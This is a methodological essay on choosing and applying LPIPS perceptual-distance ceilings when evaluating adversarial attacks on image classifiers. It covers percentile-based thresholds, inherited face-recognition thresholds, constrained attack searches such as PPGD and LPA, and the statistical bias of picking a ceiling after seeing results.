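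The 95th percentile is the 19th value, so the ceiling is 0.058, and 19 of the 20 compressed copies fall at or below it. The 90th percentile would give 0.046, the median 0.024 and the maximum 0.092. Because the choice of percentile changes the ceiling this much, the evaluator should record it before measuring anything, along with the operation, its settings and the source of the photographs.

Twenty photographs are too few, because there is a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that all 20 distances fall below the true 95th percentile. With 500 photographs, a 95% confidence interval for that percentile runs from roughly the 465th to the 485th smallest distance, which is usually narrow enough.

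With this method, unlike the others, the ceiling automatically suits the version of LPIPS in use, because the evaluator calculates the harmless distances with the same software, network and image size as the attack's distances.

*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) uses a measured reference for a related purpose. It studies whether a user can undo the training a provider has given an image generator to spoil edits of protected pictures. The score is the LPIPS between an edit of the protected picture and an edit of the clean one, so a higher score means more protection. The original generator, without this training, scores 0.225. The paper counts the protection as gone once a trained generator scores 0.225 or lower. This cut-off is easy to interpret because a generator at that level protects pictures no better than one without the training.

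### What the attacker needs

The right ceiling also depends on who will see the altered image and whether they can compare it with the original. A photographer who adds protective noise to their own pictures before publishing them has the originals and cares about quality, so even slight grain may be too much. People who see a picture that was altered to get past an automatic filter don't have the original, so grain may be acceptable as long as the picture doesn't look tampered with. If no person ever sees the image, a limit on visible change may serve no purpose.

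These considerations can show whether a ceiling should be strict or loose, but they rarely produce a number. They are more useful for designing a visibility study. In the filter example, participants could see only the altered picture and say whether anything looks wrong with it. In the photographer example, they could see both versions side by side with no time limit.

### Borrowing a ceiling from another paper

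Many evaluators take their ceiling from earlier work because it is easy, makes results look comparable, and avoids the suspicion that they picked a convenient number. But the earlier number may not have had a sound basis. For example, *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates* (2025) treats images as similar below an LPIPS of 0.2 and clearly different above 0.3, citing Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments did not establish a visibility cut-off.

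A number with a sound basis can also change its meaning on the way, because "LPIPS" refers to several different calculations. Laidlaw and colleagues' 0.5 is a good example. Their distance, in the notation used earlier for Zhang and colleagues' formula, is:

$$d_{\text{Laidlaw}}(x, x_0) = \sqrt{\sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\lVert \hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}^{\,l}_{0hw} \right\rVert_2^2}$$

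Laidlaw and colleagues' distance takes a square root that Zhang and colleagues' formula lacks, and it leaves out the fitted channel weights. The square root alone makes a big difference for small distances. Squaring Laidlaw and colleagues' limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 gives 0.0625, 0.25 and 1. The ceiling in the FARE study, 0.05, is a squared distance, and its square root is about 0.22. So although 0.5 is ten times 0.05, the two limits differ by a factor of only about 2.2 on Laidlaw and colleagues' scale, or 5 on the squared scale, if the weights are ignored.

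No exact conversion exists between a formula that uses the weights and one that doesn't, because the weights' effect depends on which channels changed. The made-up two-layer network from earlier gives an LPIPS of 0.155 with Zhang and colleagues' formula. Without the weights, layer 1 contributes the average of 0.08 and 0, which is 0.04, and layer 2 contributes 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. The square root of their sum, 0.44, is 0.66. The same pair of images is therefore within a ceiling of 0.5 under Zhang and colleagues' formula but exceeds it under the unweighted one.

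*R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) makes this kind of switch. It cites Laidlaw and colleagues for the claim that people can see a difference when LPIPS is above 0.5, but its own formula is the squared, weighted one. The claim is also stronger than the evidence, since most participants answered "same" at a limit of 0.5. *GreedyPixel* (2025) gives another version of the formula, with one weight per layer instead of one per channel.

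The right ceiling also depends on which image classifier measures the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues found that distances from AlexNet were about twice as large as those from ResNet-50, so they halved the limit from 0.5 to 0.25 when they used ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, the average distances for one set of attacks were 1.13 with AlexNet and 0.88 with a specially trained ResNet-50, a ratio of only 1.3. A conversion factor from one dataset may therefore be wrong for another.

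Colour values are also easy to get wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues specify values from −1 to 1. If someone passes values from 0 to 1 to the same software, it processes a paler picture in which every change is half as large.

Image size varies too. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports distances at 224 by 224 pixels, while Ghildyal and Liu shrink their patches from 256 by 256 to 64 by 64.

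The official LPIPS code has changed between releases. The original release, version 0.0, didn't rescale colour values before they entered the network, and version 0.1 added that step. Ghildyal and Liu list a score of 68.1% for LPIPS with VGG on the human judgements, while Zhang and colleagues reported 69.2%, although the AlexNet scores are identical. A different release of the code or weights could explain the VGG gap.

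An evaluator who borrows a ceiling should copy the whole calculation, including the network, weights, formula, colour scale, image size and software version. If that isn't possible, they can borrow the rule behind the number, such as "the 95th percentile of the website's compression", and recompute the number with their own setup.

### An inherited threshold in face recognition

Research on facial privacy shows what can happen when researchers copy a number for years. Facial privacy tools slightly alter a photograph so that face-recognition systems no longer match it to the person. These systems turn each face into a list of numbers, measure how similar two lists are, and report a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Evaluators typically want a threshold at which only 1% of pairs of different people are wrongly matched.

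Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined how researchers had evaluated 13 such methods. Ten of the evaluations used the same four thresholds, one for each of four standard recognition models. The earliest use that they could date was in 2021, and seven later code bases contain the same values to six decimal places. No paper in the chain explains where the values came from.

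To test the thresholds, Parlayıcı and colleagues took 500 unaltered photographs of faces and counted the false matches among all 124,750 possible pairs. They prepared the photographs in two ways. Real systems usually find the face, straighten it and crop the picture around it. Most of the published evaluations did not straighten the face, and many just shrank the whole photograph.

| Recognition model | Inherited threshold | Threshold for 1% on cropped faces | Threshold for 1% on whole photographs | False matches on cropped faces | False matches on whole photographs |
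|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

The inherited thresholds work acceptably on cropped faces but are too low for whole photographs. The models give higher similarity scores to whole photographs of different people because the photographs share backgrounds and framing.

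Setting the threshold too low produces more matches, which makes tools look weaker in a "dodging" test and stronger in an "impersonation" test. A tool succeeds at dodging if the altered photograph no longer matches its owner, and at impersonation if the photograph matches a chosen stranger. When Parlayıcı and colleagues ran two published impersonation tools with a corrected threshold, the tools' success rates fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%.

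These thresholds apply to similarity between faces, not to LPIPS, but an LPIPS ceiling could easily go wrong in the same way. The thresholds went wrong because the preparation of the images changed while the number stayed the same, even though nobody adjusted it after seeing results. Parlayıcı and colleagues fixed this by keeping the 1% rule and recalculating the threshold for each way of preparing the photographs.

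### What staying under the ceiling does not guarantee

An LPIPS below the ceiling does not prove that a change is invisible, as the visibility study shows, or that the picture still means the same thing. A few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8 on a photographed price tag, and they may add very little to LPIPS.

An LPIPS ceiling also makes sense only if the attack edits an existing image. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* includes a rival method that instead generates a new picture from a category name. LPIPS then compares two different pictures of, say, a dog, and a ceiling on it has little to do with how hard the attack is to notice.

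LPIPS depends on a neural network, and attackers can fool neural networks. Kettunen and colleagues showed in 2019 that images can look alike and still have a large LPIPS distance. Ghildyal and Liu tested this more systematically in 2023. They used Zhang and colleagues' image sets, each with an original and two distorted copies, and kept 12,227 sets in which all the judges had chosen the same copy as closer to the original. They then altered that copy slightly until LPIPS ranked it as farther from the original than the other copy.

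LPIPS with AlexNet had ranked 11,303 of the sets the same way the judges did. PGD reversed 78% of those rankings while changing each value by less than 4 levels out of 255. An attack that takes a single large step reversed 64%, and changing just one pixel reversed 82%. Plain L2 distance was more robust, with 24%, 39% and 43% reversed in the same three tests.

Ghildyal and Liu judged the changes imperceptible by eye, without a new study with participants. The patches were also only 64 pixels wide, so one pixel counts for more than it would in a full photograph. Still, the LPIPS distances of the two copies differed by 0.17 on average before the attack, so some of the faint changes may have raised LPIPS by more than a ceiling of 0.05 would allow in total.

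*R-LPIPS* reports an even larger effect. Ghazanfari and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 0.05 to push LPIPS as high as possible, and nearly all the test images ended up with an LPIPS above 0.5. They call such changes nearly imperceptible, which may understate how visible they are. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.05 is almost 13 levels out of 255, and Laidlaw and colleagues' participants noticed 39% of the L-infinity changes at a limit of 8 levels.

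LPIPS can also make the opposite error and give a visible change a low distance. Another experiment in *R-LPIPS* covers both errors. Ghazanfari and colleagues altered one of the two distorted copies to make LPIPS disagree with the human choice. The attack had to raise the copy's distance if people had preferred it and lower the distance if they had rejected it. With a pixel budget of 8/255, agreement with people on distortions made by neural networks fell from 83.5% to about 70%. This result combines the two directions, so it doesn't show which is easier.

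The two errors bias the success rate in opposite directions. If LPIPS is too high for a faint change, a real success counts as a failure and the model looks safer than it is. If LPIPS is too low for an obvious change, the attack counts as a success and the model looks more vulnerable than it is.

How much this matters depends on the attack. An ordinary PGD attack on a classifier doesn't take LPIPS into account, so any errors in LPIPS are incidental. An attack that searches within the ceiling gains from any visible change that LPIPS underrates. LPA is one such attack, and people noticed its changes much more often than PPGD's at the same limit. For such attacks, the evaluator should plan to show people a random sample of the successes.

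Researchers have tried to build distances that are harder to fool. Ghazanfari and colleagues retrained LPIPS on attacked images. Their version agreed with people about as often as the original on most kinds of distortion, and on the neural-network distortions it kept about 75% agreement under the same attack, against 70% for the original. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) still describes LPIPS as vulnerable, along with DreamSim, a newer distance that combines several networks. It builds a more robust distance from versions of CLIP (a model that links images to text) trained to resist attacks. It also discusses LipSim, which limits how fast its network's output can change as the pixels change, and so can guarantee a bound on the effect of small alterations. Switching to any of these would require a new ceiling, since an LPIPS value has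 no meaning on a different scale.

### The objection that every ceiling is arbitrary

Careful measurement narrows the range of defensible ceilings, but the choice within that range is still a guess. Nothing makes the 95th percentile more correct than the 90th, or 15% of viewers more correct than 10%.

A ceiling fixed before the attack is run can't depend on the result, even if the number is arbitrary. The attack on FARE succeeded about eight times as often at a ceiling of 0.1 as at 0.05. An evaluator who sees both rates before choosing a ceiling can report the lower one to defend the detector or the higher one to criticise it. Picking one of the two ceilings at random before the attack would be a poor way to choose, but it wouldn't favour either side.

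A ceiling fixed early can still be a poor one, as the face-recognition thresholds show, so an evaluator still needs a reason for the number. Publishing the full success curve lets readers who prefer a different ceiling look up the success rate there.

The ceiling also has to be independent of other people's results. An evaluator who has read the FARE paper knows that its attack almost never succeeds below an LPIPS of 0.05. If they adopt 0.05 for a similar attack on a similar detector, they have fixed the ceiling in advance but can guess the result. A percentile rule reduces this problem because the evaluator commits to the rule before knowing what ceiling it will produce.

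## Making the attack search within the ceiling

The simplest way to apply a ceiling is to filter afterwards by running an ordinary attack, measuring the LPIPS of each result, and discarding the successes above τ. The alternative is to search within the ceiling by making the limit part of the attack's optimization.

Filtering afterwards gives only a lower bound on vulnerability. In the earlier example with 200 eligible images, 45 successes were within the ceiling and 75 were above it. For those 75 images, and for the 80 on which the attack failed, a different alteration within the ceiling might have fooled the model, but the attack didn't search for one. The filtered rate of 22.5% is therefore a minimum, and the true share of images vulnerable within the ceiling could be much higher.

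Ordinary attacks often change an image more than they need to. PGD moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, so a value that barely affects the model's answer changes as much as one that affects it a lot. The unnecessary changes still add to LPIPS and can push a successful attack over the ceiling. This makes the model look more robust than it is, which matters most when the evaluator wants to claim robustness. The low success rates for FARE came from filtering after the attack, so they are lower bounds too.

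Checking the image at every step of the attack, instead of only the last, improves the search with little extra computation. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, did this with SSIM, an older similarity measure in which higher scores mean more alike. They ran PGD on CIFAR-10 classifiers with three different defences and kept the successful image most similar to the original from each run. When they required an SSIM of at least 0.8, the success rate rose by about 6% to 11%. But this method only finds successful images that the attack already produces along the way.

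### Clipping afterwards compared with searching under a cap

*How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian and colleagues, October 2026) tests what happens when a limit is applied after the attack instead of during it, though the limit is on changes to pixel values, not LPIPS. The attacks have an L1 budget, which restricts the total size of these changes, so an attack can make a few large changes or many small ones. Shirian and colleagues capped the change to any single value and tested how often the attacks would still succeed.

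A projection after every step enforced the cap. It shrinks all the changes by a common amount, trims any that still exceed the cap down to it, and adjusts the common amount until the total fits the budget. The attack can then continue and use the freed budget on other pixels.

In the comparison runs, the attacks had no cap, and the finished changes were clipped afterward. The test used 4,750 CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, a total budget of 4 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and a cap of 16/255. APGD-L1 is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and FMN-L1 searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image.

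| Attack | Success with no cap | Success after clipping | Success when searching under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 95.58% | 46.72% | 92.21% |
| FMN-L1 | 95.96% | 3.83% | 91.94% |

Searching under the cap raised attack success by 45.49 percentage points over clipping for APGD-L1 and by 88.11 points for FMN-L1. The cap lowers FMN-L1's success rate by about four points when the attack searches under it, but clipped results alone would suggest that the cap stops nearly all of its attacks.

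Clipping does so badly because it can remove most of the change an attack makes. Suppose an attack spends its budget of 4 on eight pixel values, changing each by 0.5. Clipping each change to the cap of about 0.063 leaves a total change of about 0.5, so seven eighths of the budget is lost. An attack that searches under the cap can spread the full 4 over 64 or more values. Clipping probably harms FMN-L1 more because that attack searches for changes that only just work, so removing even a little can make them fail.

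This experiment illustrates the LPIPS case but does not measure it. It used a cap on pixel values, which is a much simpler limit than LPIPS, and it clipped images that exceeded the cap, whereas filtering would discard them. Filtering would not have produced more successes here, because clipping leaves unchanged any successful image already within the cap. The gap for an LPIPS ceiling could be larger or smaller, depending on how much unnecessary distortion the attack adds.

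### Projection, penalties and the least distorted success

One way to keep an attack within an LPIPS ceiling is projection, as in PGD. With an L-infinity budget, projection is easy because the attack can clip each pixel value separately. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) explains that projection has no exact formula for most distances beyond the common pixel norms. LPIPS is one of these distances, so the attack has to approximate the projection.

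Another way is to add a penalty for high LPIPS to the quantity that the attack optimizes. The penalty's weight is hard to choose. If it is too low, the results exceed the ceiling, and if it is too high, the attack barely changes the image. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework* that no single weight suits every image, since some need only a slight change to fool the model and others need a large one. Their attack uses SSIM. As it runs, it raises the weight when the image becomes too distorted and lowers it when the image could be distorted further.

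The attack can also search for the smallest LPIPS at which the model makes a mistake. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) presents such an attack, which works with LPIPS as well as with pixel norms. It suits the success curve well because the curve depends on the lowest successful LPIPS for each image.

Building the distance into the search usually helps, but not always. Hameed and György compared an attack that optimizes SSIM with the elastic net attack, which limits pixel norms. Against the strongest of their CIFAR-10 defences, the SSIM attack's success rate was 10 points higher at a minimum SSIM of 0.8 and 20 points higher at 0.9. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the elastic net attack did slightly better at minimums above 0.8. Starting the SSIM search from the elastic net attack's output gave the best results on MNIST, so an evaluator who already has successful examples from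 an ordinary attack can start the search from those.

### Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent

Laidlaw and colleagues developed two attacks for LPIPS. The first, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), follows the same pattern as PGD, but its step and projection are harder to compute.

Write $\phi(x)$ for the long list of scaled features that their version of LPIPS extracts from an image. The distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their lists, and the attack tries to solve

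$$\max_{x'} \; L(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert_2 \le \tau$$

Here $L$ is the margin loss, the model's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the right one. A positive value means the attack succeeded.

At each step, PPGD looks for the change $\delta$ that raises $L$ the most while moving a set distance $\eta$ in LPIPS. It relies on approximations that hold for small changes. It treats the classifier's loss as linear, so the gain is $g^\top \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient. It also treats the features as linear, so they change by $J\delta$. $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each feature changes with each pixel value. The squared LPIPS distance is then a quadratic function of $\delta$, and the problem becomes

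$$\max_{\delta} \; g^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta^\top J^\top J\, \delta \le \eta^2$$

This has an exact solution:

$$\delta^* = \eta\, \frac{(J^\top J)^{-1} g}{\lVert J (J^\top J)^{-1} g \rVert_2}$$

The inverse matrix gives more weight to changes that add little LPIPS. Suppose an image has two pixels, and raising either one increases the loss equally fast, but the first changes the LPIPS features twice as fast as the second. A step of 0.1 in LPIPS that changes both pixels equally moves each by 0.045 and raises the loss by 0.089. The formula's step, of the same LPIPS size, moves the first by 0.022 and the second by 0.089, which raises the loss by 0.112, or 25% more.

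For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $J^\top J$ has about 23 billion entries, so inverting it directly is impractical. PPGD instead solves $J^\top J \delta = g$ approximately with the conjugate gradient method, which only needs the products of the matrix with a series of vectors, so the matrix is never stored. To find $Jv$ for a vector $v$, the attack shifts the image slightly in that direction and measures how the features change. It then multiplies the result by $J^\top$ using backpropagation. Laidlaw and colleagues run five conjugate gradient iterations, then scale the result to the right length.

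If the new image exceeds the ceiling, PPGD projects it back with a version of Newton's method, which moves the image in the direction that lowers LPIPS fastest and usually takes two or three steps. Laidlaw and colleagues also describe a simpler projection by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval on the straight line between the altered image and the original to find where the line crosses the ceiling.

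### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) uses a penalty instead:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(x') - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert_2 - \tau\right)$$

The penalty is zero below the ceiling and $\lambda$ times the excess above it. With a ceiling of 0.5 and an image whose LPIPS distance is 0.6, the penalty is 0.001 if $\lambda$ is 0.01, which hardly matters, and 10 if $\lambda$ is 100, which probably outweighs any gain in the loss.

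LPA starts with $\lambda$ at 0.01 and runs a full series of gradient steps. The step size, measured in LPIPS, shrinks from τ to a tenth of τ. If the image ends up over the ceiling, the attack multiplies $\lambda$ by ten and runs the series again. If the image is still over the ceiling after five rounds in all, the attack projects it back within the ceiling.

Laidlaw and colleagues also made a faster version, Fast-LPA, for training models to resist attacks. It raises $\lambda$ during a single series and skips the final projection. They warn against using it for evaluation because its results can exceed the ceiling.

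Both attacks use the unweighted, square-rooted version of LPIPS, so an evaluator whose ceiling refers to the standard version has to substitute the standard distance in the code. Otherwise, entering 0.05 would set a ceiling of 0.0025 on the squared scale, and the distance would still lack the standard version's weights.

### Different searches at the same ceiling

The choice of search method can matter a great deal, even under the same ceiling. In *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond $\ell_p$ Metrics*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) ran Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks on an ImageNet-100 classifier trained to resist perceptual attacks, with a ceiling of 0.5 on the square-rooted scale. They also ran their own method, PWCF, which uses a general-purpose solver for constrained optimization. They counted any image over the ceiling as a failure.

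| Method | Results over the ceiling | Success within the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 41.6% | 56.8% |
| PPGD | 0% | 38.5% |
| LPA | 0% | 97.0% |
| PWCF | 0% | 100% |

An evaluator who used only PPGD would report that the classifier withstands more than 60% of attacks, even though every image has a successful attack within the ceiling. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar gap on a classifier of this type. Its accuracy was 75.7% on unaltered images, 31.1% under PPGD and 1.6% under LPA, so PPGD succeeded about 59% of the time and LPA about 98%.

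Searching within the ceiling therefore also gives a lower bound, though usually a much tighter one than filtering does. These results compare one search with another, and neither paper measured how far an ordinary attack's success rate would fall if its outputs were filtered at the same LPIPS ceiling.

### Combining the ceiling with a pixel budget

Many attacks have a pixel budget ε as well as an LPIPS ceiling, and a success has to satisfy both. If the pixel budget is very small, almost every result may fall below the ceiling anyway. Raising the ceiling would then barely change the success rate, and the evaluator would be measuring the effect of the pixel budget instead.

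If successes above the LPIPS ceiling are filtered out only after the attack, a larger pixel budget can lower the success rate. Suppose an attack with a budget of 4/255 fools the model on 50 of 100 images, all within the ceiling. With a budget of 8/255, it fools the model on 80 but changes every image more, and only 30 of the successes stay within the ceiling. The filtered rate falls from 50% to 30%, even though the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one did. Pooling the results from several pixel budgets avoids this.

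When an attack searches under both a pixel budget and an LPIPS ceiling, it is safer to clip to the pixel budget first and then use the bisection projection. Clipping can raise LPIPS, so clipping last may push an image that was just under the ceiling over it. The bisection projection moves the image in a straight line towards the original, which shrinks every pixel change by the same factor and so keeps the image within the pixel budget.

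### Exploiting the weaknesses of LPIPS

An attack that searches within the ceiling benefits from visible changes that LPIPS underrates. The gradient pushes the attack towards these changes because they add little to the LPIPS distance. This can inflate the success rate, which is the opposite of the error that filtering causes.

Retrained versions of LPIPS might reduce the problem, but they are hard to compare with the original. Ghazanfari and colleagues ran both of Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks with their own retrained distance, R-LPIPS, against a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist perceptual attacks. The model was fairly robust under LPIPS but highly vulnerable under R-LPIPS. Attacks using R-LPIPS may find weaknesses that attacks using LPIPS miss, or the R-LPIPS ceiling may allow larger changes because the two scales differ.

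One safeguard is to measure the successful images with a second distance that the search didn't use. If an attack lowers LPIPS but the other distance stays high, the evaluator should look at those images before trusting the success rate. The two distances can share a weakness, so the evaluator should still show a sample of the images to people.

### Checking that the ceiling held

The evaluator should measure LPIPS on the saved images with code separate from the attack and report how many images exceed the ceiling. Even attacks designed to stay within a limit can exceed it. When Liang and colleagues replaced the margin loss with cross-entropy loss, 5.44% of PPGD's results and 0.62% of PWCF's exceeded the ceiling.

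An attack can also stop too far below the ceiling. Laidlaw and colleagues' Newton projection aims for a distance 0.01 below the limit to make sure it gets inside. This margin hardly matters with a ceiling of 0.5, but with a ceiling of 0.05 it would leave a fifth of the allowed distance unused. A plot of the final distances helps to spot attacks that stop short.

If the success rate falls as τ rises across separate runs, the search has missed successes. A success curve drawn from a single set of results can't reveal this. In Laidlaw and colleagues' runs, PPGD's success rate rose from 47.9% at a limit of 0.25 to 68.6% at 0.5 and 91.8% at 1.

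The reversal described earlier, in which an attack did better with a pixel cap than without one, was largest at a cap of 32/255, where Shirian and colleagues' attack succeeded on 78.75% of images, against 63.50% with no cap. On another classifier, a looser cap of 64/255 beat no cap by 4 points after one run, but by only 2 points after five runs of each version, because the extra searching recovered some of the missed successes.

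Separate runs can also show how many successes filtering would have missed. Suppose a run at a ceiling of 0.5 finds successful attacks with an LPIPS of at most 0.1 on 20% of images, while a new run with the ceiling set to 0.1 succeeds on 45%. The first run's curve then understates vulnerability at 0.1 by at least 25 percentage points. Such understatement is particularly likely with LPA, because its penalty is zero below the ceiling, so nothing pushes the distance lower.

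## What goes wrong when the ceiling is chosen after a pilot

Suppose an evaluator attacks 50 images before choosing a ceiling. Most of the successes have an LPIPS between 0.08 and 0.15 and the altered images look acceptable, so 0.15 seems like a sensible limit. How much harm this does depends on whether the evaluator then counts only new images or also includes the 50 from the pilot. Some evaluators go further and choose the ceiling after seeing the final results.

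### Testing the ceiling on new images

If the evaluator freezes the ceiling at 0.15 and then attacks 150 held-out images, the measured rate is an unbiased estimate of ASR(0.15). These images had no influence on the ceiling, so the sampling error averages out to zero, and the Wilson interval described earlier applies.

When the ceiling is taken from the pilot's own successes, the success rate measures how often the attack works at distances where we already saw it work. A ceiling from a visibility study would instead make the rate a measure of how often the attack works when the change is hard to see.

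Choosing the ceiling from pilot results can make the success rate on new images almost independent of the model and the attack. Suppose the evaluator sets the ceiling at the LPIPS where the attack has succeeded on 25 of the 50 pilot images. The LPIPS distances at which the attack first succeeds on each pilot image divide the scale into 51 intervals, 25 of them below the ceiling. A new image's distance is equally likely to fall in any interval, so the expected success rate on new images is 25/51, or 49%. This holds for any model and any attack, as long as the attack nearly always reaches 25 successes in the pilot. The rate would be about 49% whether the attack reached 25 successes at an LPIPS of 0.02 or 0.4.

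In a single evaluation, the true attack success rate at the chosen ceiling could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, depending on which 50 images were in the pilot. The held-out result would therefore reflect the chance selection of pilot images rather than the model's vulnerability.

This can happen even if the evaluator never looks at success rates. If they set the ceiling at the 95th percentile of the attack's own LPIPS values, about 95% of its outputs will pass, no matter how visible the changes are.

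This is still the mildest of the three situations, because it can be repaired. If a visibility study later finds that people rarely notice changes at 0.15, the held-out rate can be used to answer the original question. If people notice most of them, the rate is still correct for a ceiling of 0.15, but it measures the success of attacks that are mostly visible.

### Counting the pilot images again

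An evaluator with few images may want to keep the pilot results in the final count. Let $p$ be the true success rate at the chosen ceiling, and let $b$ be the amount by which the pilot's rate differs from it by chance. If $n_p$ of the $n$ images come from the pilot, the expected pooled rate is

$$\frac{n_p\,(p+b) + (n-n_p)\,p}{n} = p + b\,\frac{n_p}{n}$$

For example, suppose the true rate is 40%, but the attack succeeded on 24 of the 50 pilot images, or 48%, which is 8 points too high. Another 150 images should add about 60 successes, for a total of 84 out of 200, or 42%. The new images reduce the error to 2 points but don't remove it.

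If the evaluator chose the ceiling without looking at the pilot's success rate, $b$ would average zero and cause no bias, but choosing it based on that rate makes $b$ depend on which ceiling is used. Suppose the evaluator plans to keep a strict ceiling of 0.05 if at least 24 of the 50 pilot attacks succeed, and to loosen it to 0.1 otherwise. If the true success rate at 0.05 is 40%, about 16% of pilots will have at least 24 successes. Those pilots average 25.4 successes, so $b$ averages about 11 points. In a pooled sample of 200, this biases the reports that use the strict ceiling by 2.7 points.

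Nobody would notice this bias in one evaluation, since the ordinary random error with 200 images at a success rate of 40% is about 6.8 points either way. But random errors cancel out over many evaluations, while the bias keeps the same sign whenever evaluators select in the same direction. Leaving out the pilot images removes the bias and increases the random error only modestly, from 6.8 points with 200 images to 7.8 with 150.

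### Choosing the ceiling on the final results

Suppose an evaluator wants to report that an attack succeeds half the time. They have already attacked 200 images, so they take the lowest LPIPS at which the attack succeeded on each image, sort these values, and set the ceiling at the 100th. The success rate is now 100 out of 200, or 50%, but it isn't a finding because the evaluator chose the ceiling to produce it.

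Suppose an evaluator tests 200 images on each of two models and sets each ceiling at the 100th smallest LPIPS value, which is 0.04 for one model and 0.31 for the other. Both models will show a 50% success rate under a perceptual ceiling, although the first is much easier to fool with small changes. The evaluator can instead report the two ceilings, as toxicologists report the dose of a poison that kills half of the test animals. With 200 images, a 95% confidence interval for each ceiling runs from roughly the 86th to the 115th smallest value. This is a sound way to summarise an attack, as long as the report presents the LPIPS distance as the result and the 50% as the target.

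Evaluators more often want an attack to look strong or a defence to look safe than to reach an exact percentage, and they can raise or lower the ceiling to suit either aim. Suppose a visibility study points to a ceiling of 0.08, and the success curve looks like this.

| Ceiling | Success rate | Who might prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 8% | Someone defending the model |
| 0.08 | 30% | Someone following the visibility study |
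| 0.15 | 55% | Someone promoting the attack |

Loosening the ceiling to 0.15 overstates vulnerability, because the 55% success rate includes attacks that people would probably notice. The 8% at a tightened ceiling of 0.04 overstates robustness, since it excludes attacks that people would probably not notice. FARE's published curve leaves just as much room to choose a ceiling that overstates vulnerability or robustness.

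All three percentages in the table are correct for their ceilings, and anyone who repeats the experiment will get similar numbers. A larger sample would make the percentages more precise, but with a million images the evaluator could still choose whether to report 8% or 55%.

Tightening the ceiling distorts the results more if the evaluator also filters them after the attack, because filtering already makes the model look safer than it is.

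### Picking the ceiling where two models differ most

An evaluator who chooses the ceiling after a pilot can also exploit chance differences between models. Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, with identical true success curves. The evaluator attacks a separate random sample of 100 images for each model, and every attack succeeds at some distance. The measured curves will still differ a little because the samples differ.

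Take a ceiling fixed in advance, at which both models have a true success rate of 50%. The standard error of the gap between the two measured rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.0707$$

A gap of more than 1.96 times this, or 13.9 percentage points, occurs by chance about 5% of the time, so evaluators conventionally take a larger gap to mean that the models differ.

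Now suppose the evaluator draws both curves first and picks the ceiling with the widest gap. The reported gap is

$$D = \max_{\tau} \left| \mathrm{ASR}_A(\tau) - \mathrm{ASR}_B(\tau) \right|$$

Statisticians know this quantity as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and use it to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, give the probability that it exceeds a given size by chance. For large samples of $n$ images per model, it is

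$$P\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2}}\; D > M\right) \approx 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} (-1)^{j-1} e^{-2j^2M^2}$$

For a gap of 13.9 points and 100 images per model, $M$ is $\sqrt{50} \times 0.139$, or 0.98. The first two terms of the sum are 0.293 and −0.001, which add up to 0.292. So two equally vulnerable models will show a gap of more than 13.9 points at some ceiling about 29% of the time, nearly six times the 5% that the evaluator intended. Wei and Dudley also give an exact formula for samples of equal size, and it yields 28% here.

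Attacking more images doesn't reduce the 29%. With 1,000 images per model, the cut-off at a fixed ceiling shrinks to 4.4 points, but the gaps that arise by chance between the curves shrink in the same proportion, so $M$ is still 0.98.

An evaluator can correct for the selection by requiring a wider gap. The same formula gives a 5% cut-off of 19.2 points for the widest gap, instead of 13.9. If both models face the same images, the evaluator can find the cut-off by simulation. For each image, the evaluator swaps the two models' distances with probability one half, then redraws both curves and records the widest gap. After several thousand repetitions, the cut-off is the gap that only 5% of them exceed.

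The 29% figure assumes the evaluator can choose freely among all ceilings. If the evaluator chooses from only three and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is at most 15%. The risk is also lower if many attacks never succeed, because the curves then level off early and have less room to differ by chance.

### Cutoffs in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this kind of selection for decades. In cancer research, they often measure a tumour marker, such as the level of some protein, and ask whether patients with high levels die sooner. To split patients into "high" and "low" groups they need a cutpoint, and some try every possible value and keep the one with the lowest p-value. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large if the groups were really the same.)

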